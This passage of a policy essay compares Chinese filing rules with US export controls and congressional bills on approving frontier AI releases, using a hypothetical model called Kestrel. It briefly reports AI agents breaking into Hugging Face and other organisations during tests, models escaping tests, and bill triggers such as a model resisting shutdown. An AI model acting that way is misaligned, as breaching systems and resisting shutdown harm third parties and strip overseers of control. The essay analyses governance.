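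Chinese law gives regulators a reason to call this process a filing rather than a licence. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, ministries and agencies can't create a new licence through their own rules, and the *Interim Measures* are such rules. The law also requires officials to decide on a licence application, normally within 20 working days, and if they refuse it, to explain why in writing and tell the applicant how to appeal. When a filing works like a licence, officials can withhold consent without clearly having these duties. A company could still try to challenge them under China's general laws on administrative appeals, but it would first have to show that a delayed filing was a decision it could challenge.

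Section 3(c) of the American order says it creates no licensing requirement, and Section 5(c) says it gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government. In both the United States and China, a company may in practice need official agreement without having the protections of a formal licence application.

### What Chinese reviewers assess

The most detailed public account of the Chinese assessment is a technical document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard developed from it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

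- content that violates "core socialist values"
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy, such as medical information

The provider, or an outside firm it hires, builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. It must also answer nearly all of a set of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

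These pass marks make sense for ordinary content. A chatbot that gives 100 bad answers to 1,000 hard questions may be tolerable if most of the bad answers are insults or false advertising. The same marks would be useless for the safety case Buhl and colleagues sketched, which concerns very rare events that kill at least 1,000 people.

China's 2024 document tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. Reviewers might catch Kestrel giving instructions for a weapon, which are illegal content, without finding out how much fine-tuning could improve those instructions.

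Article 2 of the *Interim Measures* also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train Kestrel and use it for its own research without filing under these rules. If the model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, China's hacking laws would apply, but the developer would not have needed approval to run the test.

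### Consent without a safety case

The table compares the American cases with the Chinese filing.

| | What the developer provided | What officials judged | Appeal | Was consent legally necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Access for testers, a new safeguard and promises | "Diversion risks", without published criteria | Very limited | Yes, for use by foreign nationals |
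| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | A preview of the model and release plans | No published criteria | None known | No |
| US framework, August 2026 | Up to 30 days' access | Secret, with key terms reportedly undefined | None known | No |
| Chinese filing, since 2023 | An assessment report and details of the service | Mostly content, with published pass marks | Unclear | Arguably, before public release |

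A shortage of experts didn't stop either government from making companies wait. The Commerce Department blocked two models three days after their launch, even though CAISI is small, and Chinese officials use a checklist to review hundreds of services. But the shortage may affect what governments ask for, because approving a list of customers or counting bad answers takes far fewer experts than judging whether a week of testing shows that Kestrel can't help build a weapon.

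Immature methods didn't prevent action either. Anthropic wrote after the controls ended that the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, so governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Lutnick had acted without one, and both he and Chinese regulators before him had acted even though the software was general-purpose.

Both the United States and China have held models back, so the race between them explains less than it seemed to. Rivalry even gave the American government its grounds for doing so, because Lutnick said he feared that foreign intelligence services would use the models. Deregulation did influence the form of the policy, which is why the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. The five senators used competition with China to argue against unpredictable restrictions, writing that these would push customers toward Chinese models and noting that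 one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. A share price can rise for many reasons, but their argument gives even people who worry mainly about China a reason to prefer published rules.

Lobbying is still a plausible part of the explanation, especially for the cut from 90 days to 30. But the companies didn't get what they wanted from an informal system. Anthropic responded to the suspension by asking for a statutory process for the government to block unsafe releases, and it later circulated a bill that would leave suspensions to a judge. It also still matters where developers are based. A letter to one company in San Francisco cut off users around the world, while China's rules work mainly by controlling access to its own market.

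Both cases also suggest that governments have their own reason not to require regulator-approved safety cases, since such a law would bind officials as well as companies. An official who refused Kestrel would have to identify the step in the argument that failed, and a court might disagree. A government that can already stop a release with a letter, or by leaving an application unfiled, has less reason to seek a power with these conditions. The White House's refusal to publish its framework fits this explanation, though officials may also have wanted to keep information about cyberattacks from attackers.

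## What could bring approval requirements back

After the export controls of June 2026, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, urged Congress to pass a law on the security risks of the most advanced models. By early December, at least five proposals for a federal law on frontier models were circulating. Only one would routinely make developers wait for officials before releasing a model.

### Five proposals in Congress

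Two bills reached the U.S. House on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after an incident. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November (MeriTalk describes its main terms).

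The other two proposals are unpublished drafts. One is Anthropic's, which CNA reported on in October and the law firm Baker Botts summarised in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the other. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, outlines it as it stood in mid-September.

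| Proposal | Who decides | When | On what evidence | If the government is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under rules from the Commerce Department | Before first release, and before release of a substantially modified version | The model itself, with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans | The developer may release after 30 days, or 60 if officials extend the review |
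| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | At any time, including during training and internal use | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary one is enough for the first 45 days | The developer may proceed, and any order lapses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | After a serious incident outside testing | A determination that the incident happened | The system keeps running; once there is an order, silence on the company's petition counts as a refusal |
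| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Before or after release | Proof that a disaster is foreseeable and close at hand, with over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion | The developer may proceed |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation; the commerce secretary could demand proof and send auditors, and courts may have a role in blocking a model | Under negotiation | Whether the developer has taken "reasonable" precautions, a term still undefined in September | Not known |

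The FRONTIER Act gives the clearest standard for acceptable risk, and developers' own frameworks lack such a standard. Under the Act, a model's precautions are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the organisation would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophe, but a model's release would not depend on its verdict.

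A company that received a provisional order could ask the commerce secretary for a hearing, but no court could review the order until the secretary had made it final, unless the company raised a constitutional claim. The June export controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length could begin and end without a judge deciding whether it was justified. The bill would also stop federal officials, including the president, from using other powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because Lutnick justified that letter by citing foreign military intelligence.

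As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from making a model's release depend on certification or other approval. Trahan is reworking this part, and on 19 November she outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California could then perhaps adopt an approval requirement. Trahan's version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

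The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Read literally, that could exempt a new model from a company's first product line until it had a year of sales, although the homeland security secretary could change the definition. The incidents that allow an order include a model resisting shutdown and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

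Senate negotiators have disagreed about who should be able to stop a model. They came close to a bill but put it on hold after Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

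### Kestrel under two of the proposals

Suppose someone fine-tunes an AI model called Kestrel, and its score on a set of virology problems rises from 12 to 55 per cent. The testers think the model could now guide a novice through a difficult step in making a virus. Kestrel's developer replies that the problems test textbook knowledge, and that no novice has completed the step with its help.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA's staff could find this result on day 25 and extend their review. On day 50, they could recommend that the developer block fine-tuning on biology and run a supervised laboratory trial with a harmless virus. Deployment generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so Kestrel would have to wait even though neither side had proved its point. If the trial took four months, the launch would come about six months after the review began.

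If the review is unfinished on day 60, Kestrel can go on sale with the dispute unresolved. That gives the developer a reason to answer questions slowly. Congress could prevent this by pausing the 60-day period whenever officials are waiting for information.

Under Anthropic's draft, a registered outside evaluator would get the same 55 per cent score. Kestrel's developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If the evaluator finds the score worrying but doesn't think a disaster is imminent, Kestrel can launch. If it thinks one is imminent, it has 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which can ask a judge to halt the model.

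The government's lawyers would then have to persuade the judge that Kestrel poses an imminent risk of a biological attack that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer's experts would say that the test exaggerates what Kestrel can do. A judge who couldn't tell which side was right would probably refuse the order, because the government has to prove its case. The evaluations are also periodic, so people might already be using Kestrel by the time of the hearing.

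The same disputed score therefore keeps Kestrel off the market under the American AI Security Act but probably leaves it on the market under Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's draft protects developers better against a mistaken or vindictive official, which matters to Anthropic because it had to withdraw two models in June. The Act protects the public better when the evidence is unclear, provided officials finish their review on time.

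The American AI Security Act comes closest of the five to requiring approval, but it doesn't meet the three-part test. The developer hands over information without having to argue that its model is safe, and may release the model if officials miss the deadline. Congress could fix both problems by requiring a safety case and removing the default release.

### A disaster

In 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company hadn't tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. Officials could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines that contained alcohol.

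A drug bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed a new law in 1938 that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could start selling the drug if officials did not object within 60 days, a period they could extend. The American AI Security Act has much the same design.

Thalidomide showed how fragile this was. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the American market, distrusted the safety data and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. Meanwhile, thousands of babies in other countries were born with severe defects. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, originally aimed at high prices, and in 1962 it became the law requiring explicit approval.

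In both drug disasters, people could trace the harm to one product, a check before sale had prevented it or plausibly could have, and legislators had a bill ready. An AI disaster with these features could lead governments to require regulator-approved safety cases, though the first drug disaster led only to a rule that drugs could be sold unless the regulator objected.

The AI security incidents of July 2026 are a small test of whether such events could bring approval requirements back. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. The Hugging Face attack led members of Congress to push for incident reporting and compulsory testing before deployment, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*,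 a Politico article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, but its text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. Gottheimer had already complained on 2 June that Trump's voluntary order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Like the drug disasters, the incidents seem to have helped proposals that people already wanted.

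But they did not produce a law. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. The same day, 107 House Democrats asked the speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards (Saxena, 2026). One of them, Sam Liccardo, said that Congress was waiting for documented harm, as it had with social media. Baker Botts noted in November that no disclosed incident had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

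The bills would also have done little about the Hugging Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others, but OpenAI's agents were being tested and used an unreleased model. The American AI Security Act starts with a review before release, which is too late to prevent an accident during training or testing. The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, but the commerce secretary would have had to know about the danger before acting.

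July's incidents suggest that accidents with few victims lead to proposals for reports, audits and shutdown powers. After a deadly accident, approval requirements would be more likely to return if an official inquiry found that a competent reviewer would have refused the model. An inquiry that blamed poor monitoring would lead more naturally to better monitoring. If the model came from abroad, legislators might ban foreign models instead of requiring reviews of American ones.

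### A new Congress

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. As of 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll result combines two issues, so it doesn't show how many people voted for stricter safety rules.

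New majorities can hold hearings and bring bills to a vote. Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat from January, and he is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. But some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it might take over some of their work. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress starts in January will have to be reintroduced.

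If everyone votes and the Democrats stay united, they need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. President Trump can still veto whatever passes, and on 14 September he said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so on the same assumptions the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

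Rules have some support in both parties. The House has a new AI safety caucus with members from both, and the American AI Security Act has a Republican co-sponsor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed licences in 2023, pressed for a vote on an AI bill of their own.

But people who support AI rules don't necessarily support requiring approval. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked the new Congress for incident reporting, liability rules and a power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to WLRN. An approval requirement falls between these positions and might appeal to both sides, but no party leader has proposed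 one.

The midterms alone are therefore most likely to lead to audits and stop powers. A better sign that approval requirements might return would be a 2027 version of Gottheimer's bill without the default release, especially if it had enough Republican sponsors to survive a veto. Legislators wouldn't have to design a reviewing body from scratch, because an earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

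State governments may act before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more states, and Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to go beyond federal law. A state that hosts a frontier developer could then test an approval requirement while Congress was still debating audits.

### Developers asking for rules

A developer that delays its own model loses customers to rivals that don't, so even a company that wants to slow down has a reason to continue until a rule applies to everyone. An approval requirement could be that rule, and it would be much easier to pass if the companies it affected asked for it.

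In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He thought that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make models safer, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with his call.

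The essay's first practical step was to give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI. Such evaluators could notice an untested danger long before release, but their access wouldn't let them block it. The other steps need cooperation between companies and between governments, including authoritarian ones.

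In June, Anthropic also urged Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Its draft bill would impose that requirement, but only a judge could order a halt. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

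On this evidence, developers' requests lead to audits and narrow stop powers. Developers are asking for the industry to slow down while resisting giving an official the power to slow them individually. Those positions are compatible if Anthropic distrusts the present administration more than it distrusts regulation in general. A clear sign of change would be a developer endorsing a clause that barred it from releasing a model without a regulator's agreement.

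Warnings from inside the companies can also reach legislators more directly. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said a resignation at Anthropic largely motivated the Senate talks. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, left in part because he thought the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

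### Better methods for judging safety

Better assurance methods would give a regulator criteria for approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the main duties in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on prerequisites the company didn't state. If Congress passed such duties now, there would be no agreed way to tell whether a developer had met them.

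The FRONTIER Act might help bring approval requirements back. An organisation that wants a licence to assess developers must first explain its tests and methods to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It can lose the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to lack adequate precautions. After a few years, officials would have a collection of methods and some record of which had failed.

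Better methods for assessing safety cases are the most likely way to get the argued case that the first condition requires. At present officials can ask for test results, or for the kind of safety case OpenAI now favours, but they can't say what would persuade them. A useful sign of progress would be a published standard under which two independent teams usually reached the same verdict on the same safety case for Kestrel. But better methods don't create a legal duty, and without another reason to legislate they would mostly improve voluntary safety cases and audits.

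### An international agreement

Rivalry with China would matter less if the US and China both held their models back for the same tests. Each government would then need a body to run the tests and withhold permission, and that body could also judge safety cases. The US-China dialogue hasn't gone that far, and the G20 compact that Britain wants would provide for outside checks without giving governments a veto.

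Liccardo has planned a more modest bill. It would let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures, testing procedures and ways to verify results. That could lead to common tests and perhaps joint audits. An approval requirement would also need both governments to promise to block releases until officials had accepted the results. A published list of tests, backed by matching laws in both countries to hold back releases, would be stronger evidence of a move toward approval than another statement about guardrails.

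### Whether stop powers are enough

People who prefer stop powers can point out that the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would take effect as soon as the company received them. The orders could halt both training and sales, and they would cover modified versions of the model. An order could be as narrow as a ban on one use or one group of users. Developers of harmless models would not have to wait for approval.

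Companies would also have strong reasons to obey. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and someone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. With auditors inside the largest developers and a duty to report incidents, officials might well hear of a danger before a model is released.

Even an order issued the same day can be too late, because the secretary must first have evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Nobody had fine-tuned Kestrel before the developer declared it safe, so the only evidence officials had at that point was a gap in the testing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. And if Kestrel's weights are already public, an order can't retrieve the copies.

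Whether holding models for review is worthwhile depends on the size of the harm it prevents. Suppose officials hold each new model for 30 days, and each day costs its developer $5 million, as in the earlier example. Holding 100 models then costs $15 billion. Suppose also that one of them would do damage before anyone could stop it, and that the review reliably catches that one. The delay is worthwhile if the damage would exceed $15 billion.

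The break-even figure of $15 billion is 15 times the damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, so an approval requirement looks too expensive for harms near the threshold. But a serious pandemic would cost far more, even before counting deaths. If officials tested alongside the company and added only five days per model, the break-even figure would fall to $2.5 billion. Nobody knows whether one model in 100 is a realistic rate, and the calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting.

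Congress could also require less evidence for a stop order. If the secretary could suspend a model because its developer had not tested an obvious danger, officials could hold Kestrel back until someone had fine-tuned it, while models with better evidence went on sale. The secretary would still have to notice the gap before launch, so developers would need to submit their safety cases some weeks in advance.
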